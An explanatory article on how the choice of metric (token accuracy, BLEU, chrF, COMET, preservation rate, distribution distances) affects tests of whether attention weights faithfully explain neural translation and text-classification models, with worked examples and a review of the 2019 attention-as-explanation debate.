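# How the choice of metric affects tests of attention as an explanation in translation and other sequence models

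## Attention in sequence models and the idea of a faithful explanation

Attention is a neural network component that takes a weighted average over the parts of an input, computing new weights at each step. It entered language processing through machine translation. Each input token (a word or a piece of a word) gets a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. Because the weights are easy to display next to the words, people often treat them as an explanation of which input words led the model to produce each output word. Researchers have disputed that interpretation since about 2019. They test it by altering the attention or the input and measuring how the output changes.

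### How a translation model uses attention

A neural translation model writes its output from left to right. Given a source sentence $x$, it assigns a translation $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x),$$

so each new token depends both on the source and on the tokens already written. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into vectors. The other half, the decoder, produces the translation from them. Early encoders squeezed the whole sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed that bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one vector $h_j$ for each source token $j$, and their decoder mixes these vectors anew for every output token.

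The mixing works as follows. Before it writes token $i$, the decoder holds a state $s_{i-1}$, a vector that summarises its work so far. A small network $a$ compares this state with each source vector and returns a score, $e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights produce an average, the context vector $c_i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

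For example, three source tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then updates its state with $c_i$ and predicts the next token from the previous token, the new state and the context vector. Training adjusts the comparison network and the rest of the model together to make the correct translations more probable, without anyone specifying what the weights should be. On English-to-French translation, the change raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, from 17.82 to 26.75.

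Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, simplified the design. The score can be a plain dot product between the decoder's state and a source vector, and a single layer joins the context vector to that state just before the prediction. This layout makes it clear that the prediction has two inputs, the decoder's state and the context vector, and that the attention weights describe only how the model built the context vector.

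During training, the decoder usually receives the previous token of the reference translation instead of its own previous output. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, which is called teacher forcing. Real translation has no reference, so the decoder generates freely, continuing from its own output, and one changed token can alter everything after it. An experimenter who alters attention has to choose between teacher forcing and free generation. Teacher forcing keeps a wrong token from being fed into later predictions, although in a recurrent decoder the disturbed state still carries forward.

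### From a row of weights to "the model looked at this word"

The weights for one output token form a row, and the rows for a whole sentence form a grid. Bahdanau and colleagues printed such grids in greyscale, with the English source along one side and the French output along the other. When their model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weights for the next two French words fell on "Economic" and then "European". For the article in "l'homme", the weight was spread over both "the" and "man", which is sensible because the form of a French article depends on the noun. The paper describes this as the model looking at both words, a phrase that has remained in use.

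It is a figure of speech, though, and the inference behind it can fail. The encoder in this design reads the sentence in both directions, so the vector $h_j$ carries information about neighbouring words as well as word $j$, and a large weight on one position may pass on information from another. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that in a recurrent network (one that processes tokens in order and carries a state forward) an input token can influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state as well as through attention.

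Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, measured how much information can pass between positions. They trained classifiers to identify the gender of a biography's subject while putting almost no attention on pronouns, and then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. A recurrent model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a model with no recurrent layer, where information cannot pass between words before attention is applied.

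### Transformers and language models

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops recurrence and relies on attention throughout. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The model compares queries with keys to get the weights, and it averages the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

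where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Many such operations, known as heads, run side by side in every layer. The original model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight heads for each use of attention. In self-attention the source tokens attend to one another, and the output tokens attend to earlier output tokens. In cross-attention the output tokens attend to the source.

Only cross-attention corresponds to the older heatmap, and the original transformer has 48 sets of cross-attention weights, one for each head in each decoder layer. Researchers have to choose among them or combine them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for instance, average over all heads and layers. That is a reasonable convention, but it means they test only one summary of the attention.

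Attention weights also make up a smaller part of the computation in a transformer than in earlier models. A transformer layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, whose length varies, then adds back the position's earlier representation and passes the result through a feed-forward network. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) tested the raw weights alone in BERT, a transformer that fills in blanked-out words. In their sentences, a single cue word determined the grammatical form of the missing word, as a plural noun determines the choice between "this" and "these". Raw attention weights identified the cue word less well than random numbers did.

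Most large language models are decoder-only. They have no separate encoder, and self-attention runs over a single prompt containing the instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far. This means they have no cross-attention to inspect. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) notes that such models are now central to high-quality text translation. Fuxa and Macháček needed a source-to-target signal from Google's Gemma-4 E4B for a system that translates while a person is still speaking. They tested every attention head against known word alignments and kept the best eight for each language pair. Even in those heads, only about 17% of the attention fell on source words, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt.

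In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) likewise found that, across three families of open models, one small set of attention heads handled the choice of target language and another preserved meaning. Disabling either set disrupted its function. A heatmap averaged over all heads would probably hide both sets. The experiments that opened the dispute over attention used mostly recurrent models, so their results may not apply to the models in this study.

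### Other ways of scoring the input

Attention is one of several ways to get an attribution, which is any set of scores, one for each input token, said to show how much each token contributed to an output.

The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if a token's vector shifted slightly. It can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

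$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example this gives 1, the right answer. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

Erasure is more direct. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, delete a word and record how the model's prediction changes. Value zeroing, from Mohebbi and colleagues, is a less disruptive form of erasure for transformers. It sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much another token's representation changes.

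These methods can disagree about the same sentence. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares seven explanations of one prediction by a sentiment classifier. All seven gave "questionable" a high score, but only the two built from attention ranked "popular" above it. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction.

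### Faithful and plausible explanations

When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system, they found that the results made intuitive sense: the method attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". That is evidence of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for often conflating the two. They argued that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who could already tell what the model was doing would not need the explanation.

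Pruthi and colleagues built a case in which the two come apart. Their classifiers read a short biography and decided whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender was a useful clue: a recurrent model reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words in place and 93.3% without them. They then retrained it with an extra penalty,

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{\top} m),$$

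where $\alpha^{\top} m$ is the total attention on gender words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The share of attention on those words fell from 50.3% to under 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at about 96%. By the researchers' reasoning the model must still have been using gender, since it could not otherwise have done so well.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies, 50 for each version of the attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and none with the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). A reader with only the heatmap could not tell the manipulated model from the original. However, the study is tiny and uses a model trained to mislead, so it doesn't establish that ordinary attention misleads anyone.

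### The four parts of a faithfulness test

If inspection can't show whether an attention heatmap is a faithful explanation, researchers have to test it by experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested. Removing the words it ranks highest should change the model's decision, and removing the lowest-ranked words should not.

Any test of this kind has four parts: an explanation, an intervention, a score and a baseline. For a transformer, the explanation includes a choice of heads and layers. The intervention might delete words or replace the model's attention weights with different ones, known as counterfactual attention. The score measures how the model responds. The baseline gives the effect of a comparison such as deleting random words, without which a ten-point fall in the score is hard to interpret.

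The baseline also partly guards against a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised. An altered input may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and this alone may make the network's output worse. They could not think of an experimental test that separated this effect from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

Li and colleagues' work suggests that the choice of score matters too. They scored the removal of words in two ways, by the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word is removed and by the smallest set of words whose removal flips the model's decision. Suppose that, in a two-way choice, deleting one word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55, and deleting a word from another sentence lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49. The log-likelihood falls by 0.55 in the first case and by 0.04 in the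 second, but only the second deletion changes the decision.

An importance score also depends on what the output is compared with. One review in Li and colleagues' data reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and its correct label is negative. Erasing "revelatory" made the correct label more likely, so the word received an importance of −0.90, the most negative in their list. The score helps diagnose the error, but it ranks a highly influential word last as a measure of what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided correct answers in faithfulness tests because an explanation should hold for a model's mistakes as much as for its successes.

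Translation allows more choices of metric than classification, because a classifier returns one label, while a translation may contain dozens of tokens and have many acceptable wordings. An experimenter can follow the probability of a single token, count the tokens that the intervention leaves unchanged, or compare the new output with a human reference by token accuracy or BLEU. The objection just given applies to the reference-based scores, which can also hide changes. If an intervention makes three correct tokens wrong and three wrong tokens correct, token accuracy stays the same although six tokens have changed.

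Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to be graded rather than judged simply as "faithful" or "unfaithful", because every explanation simplifies and so fails somewhere. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers can assess it only through proxies, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. Those conclusions may also depend on the score. For attention, the question is how much the score matters, and whether the same explanation, tested with the same intervention and baseline, can pass by one score and fail by another.

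## How a translation is turned into a score

A reference translation might read "we want to make this material accessible to everyone .", which is ten tokens, counting the full stop. An experimenter who alters a model's attention might then get output A, "so we want to make this material accessible to everyone .", or output B, "we want to make this material available to everyone ." Both are good translations, and each differs from the reference by one word. But token accuracy and BLEU, two scores common in tests of attention, rank them in opposite order, each by a wide margin.

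### Token accuracy and BLEU

Token accuracy compares the output $\hat y$ with the reference $y$ position by position:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

where $m$ is the length of the reference and the term in the sum is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 when they don't. Output B gets 9 out of 10. Output A gets 0 out of 10, because the extra "so" pushes every later word one place to the right: "we" now stands opposite "want", "want" opposite "to", and so on to the end. On freely generated text, then, token accuracy can't tell one inserted word from a total failure. It also gives the same zero to a near-synonym and to nonsense.

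BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, takes no account of absolute position. It counts the n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) that the output shares with the reference. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it computes a precision,

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{out}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{out}}(g)},$$

where $g$ runs over the n-grams in the output. The minimum in the numerator is known as clipping. Without it, the output "to to to to" would have a perfect single-word precision of 4/4. The reference contains "to" only twice, so clipping cuts this to 2/4. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

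$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r, \end{cases}$$

with $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. The penalty is there because precision alone favours short outputs. If the model stops after "we want to make this material", all four precisions are 1, but the penalty is $e^{1-10/6} \approx 0.51$ and BLEU is 51.

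For output A the precisions are 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, and BLEU is 89.3. For output B they are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and BLEU is 65.8. The substituted word lowers BLEU so much because it is in the middle of the sentence, where it breaks two of the nine bigrams, three of the eight trigrams and four of the seven 4-grams. If the model had instead replaced the first word, writing "i want" for "we want", BLEU would have been 88.0. Token accuracy is 9 out of 10 for both substitutions. Part of any change in BLEU therefore depends on the changed word's position in the sentence.

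BLEU also doesn't measure meaning. An output C, "we want to make this material inaccessible to everyone .", means the opposite of the reference, yet its BLEU is 65.8, the same as output B's. Any word absent from the reference would lower the score by the same amount in that position.

### Character overlap and learned metrics

A related score, chrF, which Popović introduced in 2015, works on characters, so a word with a slightly wrong ending still earns partial credit. It averages precision and recall over character n-grams, normally of lengths 1 to 6, and combines the two averages, $P$ and $R$:

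$$\text{chrF}_\beta = 100 \cdot (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. The usual setting is $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight than precision. The variant chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs.

| Output | Token accuracy | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "so" added at the front | 0/10 | 89.3 | 99.1 |
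| B: "available" for "accessible" | 9/10 | 65.8 | 80.6 |
| C: "inaccessible" for "accessible" | 9/10 | 65.8 | 93.1 |

On this sentence, chrF, unlike BLEU, gives a higher score to the output with the reversed meaning than to the one with the near-synonym, because "inaccessible" contains the whole word "accessible".

Learned metrics are an attempt to get past spelling. The best known is COMET, which Rei and colleagues introduced in 2020. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it, a pretrained multilingual encoder turns the source $x$, the output $\hat y$ and the reference $y$ into vectors, and a further network maps these to a number:

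$$\text{COMET}(x, \hat y, y) = f_\theta\big(E(x), E(\hat y), E(y)\big).$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring the metric's score close to the ratings people gave to a set of translations. Because the metric compares representations of whole sentences, it can in principle penalise "inaccessible" and accept "available". However, it has no closed formula that a reader could check by hand, and its scores depend on the ratings used in training. Variants such as CometKiwi score the output against the source alone, without a reference.

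### Comparing a model with a reference or with itself

The scores described so far compare the model's output with a human translation, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-provided answers applies when these scores are used to test faithfulness. The alternative is to compare the model's output after the intervention with its output before.

Suppose output B was the original translation and the model, with its attention altered, produces the reference word for word. Token accuracy rises from 9 to 10 out of 10, and BLEU rises from 65.8 to 100. An experimenter who looks only for a fall in quality will correctly conclude that the intervention did no harm. The experimenter may also conclude that the model was not relying on its attention weights, but this does not follow, because the intervention changed a word in the translation.

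The preservation rate picks this up. If $\hat y$ is the original output, of length $m$, and $\hat y'$ is the output after the intervention, then

$$\text{preservation rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat y'_i = \hat y_i].$$

Here it is 9/10. It is calculated like token accuracy, but with the model's own output in place of the reference. BLEU and chrF can also be computed with a model's output as the reference. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for instance, scored models with both metrics, using human translations as the target in one set of experiments and another model's translations in a second. So "we measured BLEU" doesn't fully describe a test unless the reader also knows what the output was compared with.

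Scoring a model against its own original output counts a harmless synonym as heavily as a gross error, and doesn't show whether the new output is better or worse. Translation quality is the right thing to measure when testing whether a model needs its attention to translate well, but it is only indirect evidence of whether a heatmap shows what produced a particular output.

### Probabilities under the surface

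Preservation rate moves only when a different token comes out on top. The log-probability of the original output also picks up smaller shifts, like the log-likelihood that Li and colleagues used for classifiers. The experimenter feeds the original translation back to the altered model, token by token, and adds up

$$\log p'(\hat y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p'(\hat y_i \mid \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{i-1}, x),$$

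where $p'$ is the model with the intervention in place. The fall from the unaltered model's value is the score.

The same total can come from very different changes, though. Take a ten-token output in which every token originally had probability 0.9. If the intervention lowers all ten to 0.6, the log-probability falls by about 4.05, and a decoder that always takes the most probable token produces the same translation as before. If it leaves nine at 0.9 and lowers the tenth to 0.016, the log-probability falls by about the same amount, but the tenth token is almost certain to change. Longer outputs also tend to show larger falls because they have more terms, so researchers often divide by the length.

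The log-probability covers only the tokens that the model originally chose. Distances between whole distributions cover the alternatives too. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's distributions over the vocabulary for the next token, before and after the intervention. The total variation distance is

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |p_v - q_v|,$$

and the Hellinger distance is

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\Big[\sum_{v} \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

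*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses the Hellinger distance to measure how much the next-token predictions of Llama and Mistral models change when parts of the input are blanked out. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common.

Suppose the model gives "accessible" a probability of 0.6 and "available" 0.4. After the intervention, "accessible" still has 0.6, but the remaining 0.4 has moved to "usable". The chosen token and its log-probability are the same, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4 and the Hellinger distance is 0.63.

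The two distances differ mainly in how they treat unlikely tokens. Moving one percentage point of probability from a token at 0.5 to another at 0.3 gives a total variation distance of 0.01 and a Hellinger distance of about 0.008. If the same point goes to a token that previously had zero probability, total variation is still 0.01, but Hellinger rises to about 0.07. An experimenter who uses Hellinger will therefore report larger effects for interventions that change the probabilities of unlikely tokens, even if none of those tokens would ever have appeared in the translation.

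Neither distance shows whether the translation changes, because the top token is easier to displace when the second is almost as probable. The top token can change only if the total variation distance is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. A translation can therefore stay the same when the average distance is large, or change in several uncertain places when it is small.

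### One step at a time, or the whole translation

The same formula can also give the same model different scores depending on how the model generates text. Output A scored 0 out of 10 because the model wrote freely. With teacher forcing, the experimenter records the model's wrong guess "so" at the first position, then supplies "we" before the model predicts the second token. If the model would otherwise have followed the reference, it gets "want" and everything after it right, and its token accuracy is 9 out of 10.

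An experimenter can also alter the attention at only one step, leaving the decoder's earlier computation unchanged. The distance between the next-token distributions with and without the change then isolates the direct effect of that row of weights. This measurement leaves out the later errors that the change would cause in free decoding, which may be most of what a user would notice. In free decoding, though, a low preservation rate may reflect fifty separate changes or a single early one. A simple shift affects BLEU less, as output A illustrates, but if the model continues with a different wording, BLEU cannot separate the original change from its consequences either.

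Position-by-position comparison is even less useful for longer outputs. Tests on whole generated texts often use a scalarizer, a function that turns the text into one number, and compute scores such as the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score from its values. Alignment error rate, also common in this literature, compares attention with word links drawn by people and does not score the output.

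### Pooling over a test set

Token accuracy, preservation rate and the distances are averages over tokens, and a researcher can look up which tokens changed. BLEU is normally a single figure for a whole test set. The program adds up the matching n-grams, total n-grams and lengths over all sentences, then computes the four precisions and the brevity penalty from those totals, rather than averaging the sentences' BLEU scores. If outputs A and B were the two sentences of a test set, the pooled precisions would be 19/21, 16/19, 13/17 and 10/15, and BLEU would be 78.9, whereas the average of the two sentence scores is 77.6.

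Pooling is useful in practice because a short sentence may share no 4-gram with its reference, which makes the geometric mean zero even if the translation is otherwise good. Over thousands of sentences, zero counts almost never occur. Programs that score single sentences use smoothing instead, which replaces the zero counts with small positive numbers, so their scores depend on the smoothing method.

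But pooling also lets changes cancel between sentences, much as they can cancel between tokens in token accuracy. Suppose that before an intervention the first sentence of a two-sentence test set has the n-gram counts of output A and the second has those of output B, and that the intervention swaps them. One translation gets better and the other gets worse, but BLEU is 78.9 both before and after. BLEU can also stay the same without any cancelling if the intervention replaces one word that isn't in the reference with another, such as "available" with "inaccessible". An unchanged BLEU score is therefore compatible with an intervention that altered every sentence. To rule this out, a researcher has to report something computed against the original output, even if it is only the percentage of sentences that changed.

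### Why the BLEU settings matter

BLEU depends on what counts as a token. In the running example, the full stop is a separate token. If it stays attached to the word before it, as in "everyone.", output A's score falls from 89.3 to 88.0 and output B's rises from 65.8 to 66.1.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, took the output of one system in twelve translation directions and scored it with several common ways of preparing the text. From German to English, the same translations scored 31.2 after one widely used tokeniser and 33.0 with the tokenisation built into the official script of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Ignoring capital letters raised the second figure to 34.2. One English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 against a single reference translation and 25.25 against two. Replacing rare words with an "unknown" marker in both output and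 reference, an easy mistake to make, would have added about three points on English to Finnish.

Papers often left these settings out. Post could not determine which ones some influential papers had used, Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 paper among them. That paper's gain from attention, almost nine points, is far too large for tokenisation to explain, but many later claims rested on gains of less than two points. Even the test set could be ambiguous, since one popular English-to-German set exists in versions of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

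His remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference itself, applies its own tokenisation and prints a short string recording the settings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives such strings for its baselines. They record one reference, capital letters kept, the standard "13a" tokeniser, exponential smoothing and version 2.3.1, with different tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

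A single attention experiment normally uses the same settings before and after the intervention, which cancels much of the error. The error becomes a problem when a reader compares a one-point fall in one paper with a two-point fall in another, or when an experimenter sets a threshold below which a fall counts as "no effect". Token accuracy and preservation rate have a similar problem because they depend on how the model splits words into tokens. If it splits "accessible" into "access" and "ible" and "available" into "avail" and "able", output B gets two tokens wrong out of eleven instead of one out of ten.

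### How translation researchers regard BLEU now

BLEU has been out of favour as a measure of translation quality for some years. The organisers of the 2022 WMT metrics task concluded that overlap scores correlate poorly with human ratings and recommended moving beyond them, although *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that BLEU and chrF remain in wide use. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) quotes the 2021 advice "Do not use BLEU". *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) supports that advice. It compared four automatic scores with human judgements and found that two learned metrics, MetricX and COMET, agreed with them best, while BLEU's agreement was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto.

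COMET did less well in the large comparison at WMT in 2025. Lavie and colleagues checked how well each metric reproduced human comparisons between translation systems, averaged over 14 language pairs. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, chrF scored 0.789, BLEU 0.770 and the 2022 version of COMET 0.709. On individual segments all three were close, with chrF slightly ahead. The organisers called the result surprising and suggested several possible causes, including harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages.

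Part of the explanation is that some developers now tune their translation systems on learned metrics, which inflates those systems' scores. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET's agreement with people rose to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.769. BLEU's agreement was also 0.151 lower in language pairs with poor reference translations than in those with good ones, while COMET's was only 0.043 lower. The 2025 result is therefore a reason to distrust a metric that a system was tuned on, but only a weak argument for going back to BLEU.

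Large language models are now the main rivals to both. When prompted to grade translations, GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement of any metric in the comparison of systems (0.849), but it did worse than BLEU on single segments. *CompactQE* (2026) reports that open models with under 30 billion parameters can beat the traditional neural metrics at ranking systems. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some annotation tasks such models agree with people as well as people agree with one another, though that agreement is low. For its 2026 translation task, WMT stopped using automatic metrics to choose which systems people would evaluate and planned to have people evaluate all of them (Kocmi, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, 2026).

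Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems need to differ by 0.87 BLEU for an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant, and by 3.0 BLEU for an 80% chance that human raters find a significant difference in the same direction. These estimates come from pairs of separate systems and may not apply to one system before and after an intervention, but they suggest that a one-point fall in BLEU can be real and still too small for readers to notice.

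Researchers have looked for the metric that best predicts human opinion of a translation, but that metric is not necessarily the best one for testing attention. A good quality metric should give "accessible" and "available" nearly the same score, which is useful for ranking translation systems but makes it hard to detect that the model switched from one word to the other. Metrics are also unreliable on badly broken text, and scrambled attention can produce output unlike anything a working system writes. At WMT in 2025, some systems translated into Serbian using the wrong script. When the task was to pick out the worst Serbian translations, a second human annotator scored 86% on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 42% for COMET and 18% for BLEU.

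## The dispute over attention in text classifiers

The argument over whether attention explains a model's output began with text classifiers, which are easier to score than translation systems because they return only a probability for each label. Three papers from 2019 still reached different conclusions about similar models, partly because they measured different things. Their results, mostly from recurrent networks, are now of historical interest, but researchers still use and adapt the tests.

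### The argument and its two premises

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models for classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Their classification tasks all had two labels. Some models sorted film reviews into positive and negative or newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, and one picked out the hospital records of patients with diabetes. In the models behind their main conclusions, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) turns the words into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. With two labels, the rest of the model comes down to

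$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $\theta$ holds learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each word's vector has a score $z_t$, positive if it favours the label and negative if it counts against it, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these scores.

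Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it greatly should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on agreement but rejected the experiments with altered attention and the assumption that a prediction has only one explanation.

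### Do explanation methods have to agree?

To test agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared the result with two other rankings. One came from gradients. The other came from leave-one-out scores, for which they deleted a word, reran the model and recorded the total variation distance between the old and new predictions. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

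$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

On film reviews from the IMDB website, the average $\tau$ was about 0.44 between attention and gradients and about 0.34 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On the hockey and baseball posts, the average between attention and gradients was 0.07 for one label and 0.21 for the other. Agreement was much higher when an encoder that handles each word separately replaced the LSTM, at about 0.67 on the film reviews and at least 0.75 on the posts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the recurrent encoder. A gradient measures the effect of an input word, whereas an attention weight applies to a vector that also carries information from the word's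 neighbours. These results are good evidence against reading a recurrent model's heatmap as a map of input words, but weaker evidence that the weights misrepresent what the attention layer does.

Kendall's $\tau$ also counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that don't matter to someone reading a heatmap. Suppose two methods rank the same five words at the top of a 179-word review, in the same order, and order the other 174 at random. They agree on 880 of the 15,931 pairs and, on average, on half of the rest, so $\tau$ is about 0.06. A score restricted to the top five words would show perfect agreement.

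Neely and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Order in the Court*, which compared explanation methods on a recurrent model and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. According to Lopardo and colleagues, they concluded that agreement between methods should not count as a test without a proper ground truth. Two rankings that agree could both be wrong in the same way, and if they disagree, at least one is wrong somewhere, but the disagreement doesn't identify which.

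Jain and Wallace had conceded that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth. Their partial answer was that those two methods agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. But both methods measure how sensitive the output is to an input word, so some agreement is unsurprising. They also share a weakness when two words carry the same information, because deleting either one may change little and the gradient for each may be small too.

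A recent study of language models strengthens the objection. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, averaged the attention on each token over all heads and output positions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small transformer. They weighted each head's attention by the size of the vector it passed on. They then estimated how strongly the model's outputs depended on each token. Across 85 documents, the rankings of tokens by attention and by estimated dependence had an average Spearman correlation of 0.635, or 0.534 with unweighted attention. These figures aren't comparable with the values of $\tau$ above, which measure rank correlation differently. They appear more favorable to attention than the 2019 results, but they don't test the heatmap for any single output word because the attention was averaged over output positions.

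Maiorca and colleagues tested Mamba and RWKV-4, language models with no attention mechanism. The tokens that most influenced these models matched the attention of transformers about as well as a transformer's own influential tokens did. Neither model could have used a transformer's attention weights, so a correlation of this kind can reflect which words matter in the text, whatever the model. It is therefore weak evidence that the weights describe how a particular model reached its output.

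### Different attention, nearly the same prediction

For the other half of their argument, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and calculated the median total variation distance between the new predictions and the original. For one negative review, which the model had given a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when the original attention had been concentrated on a few words.

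They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original that still left the prediction within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The tolerance was a total variation distance of 0.01 for classification. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac12 \sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac12 \sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \log\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \tilde\alpha_t}{2},$$

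which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no words. Moving from weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, for instance, gives 0.46. For many texts the search got close to the maximum. In the negative review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. The main exception was the records that the model had classified as diabetic, where changing the attention usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few telltale words decided those cases.

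The classifier's formula makes the general result less surprising. If three words have scores of −8, −5 and 0 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the weighted average is −5. Putting all the attention on the second word also gives −5, and so the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 178 weights can vary freely while only one number, the weighted average, has to stay the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter also made this point, and added that the search had even more freedom because it treated each text separately.

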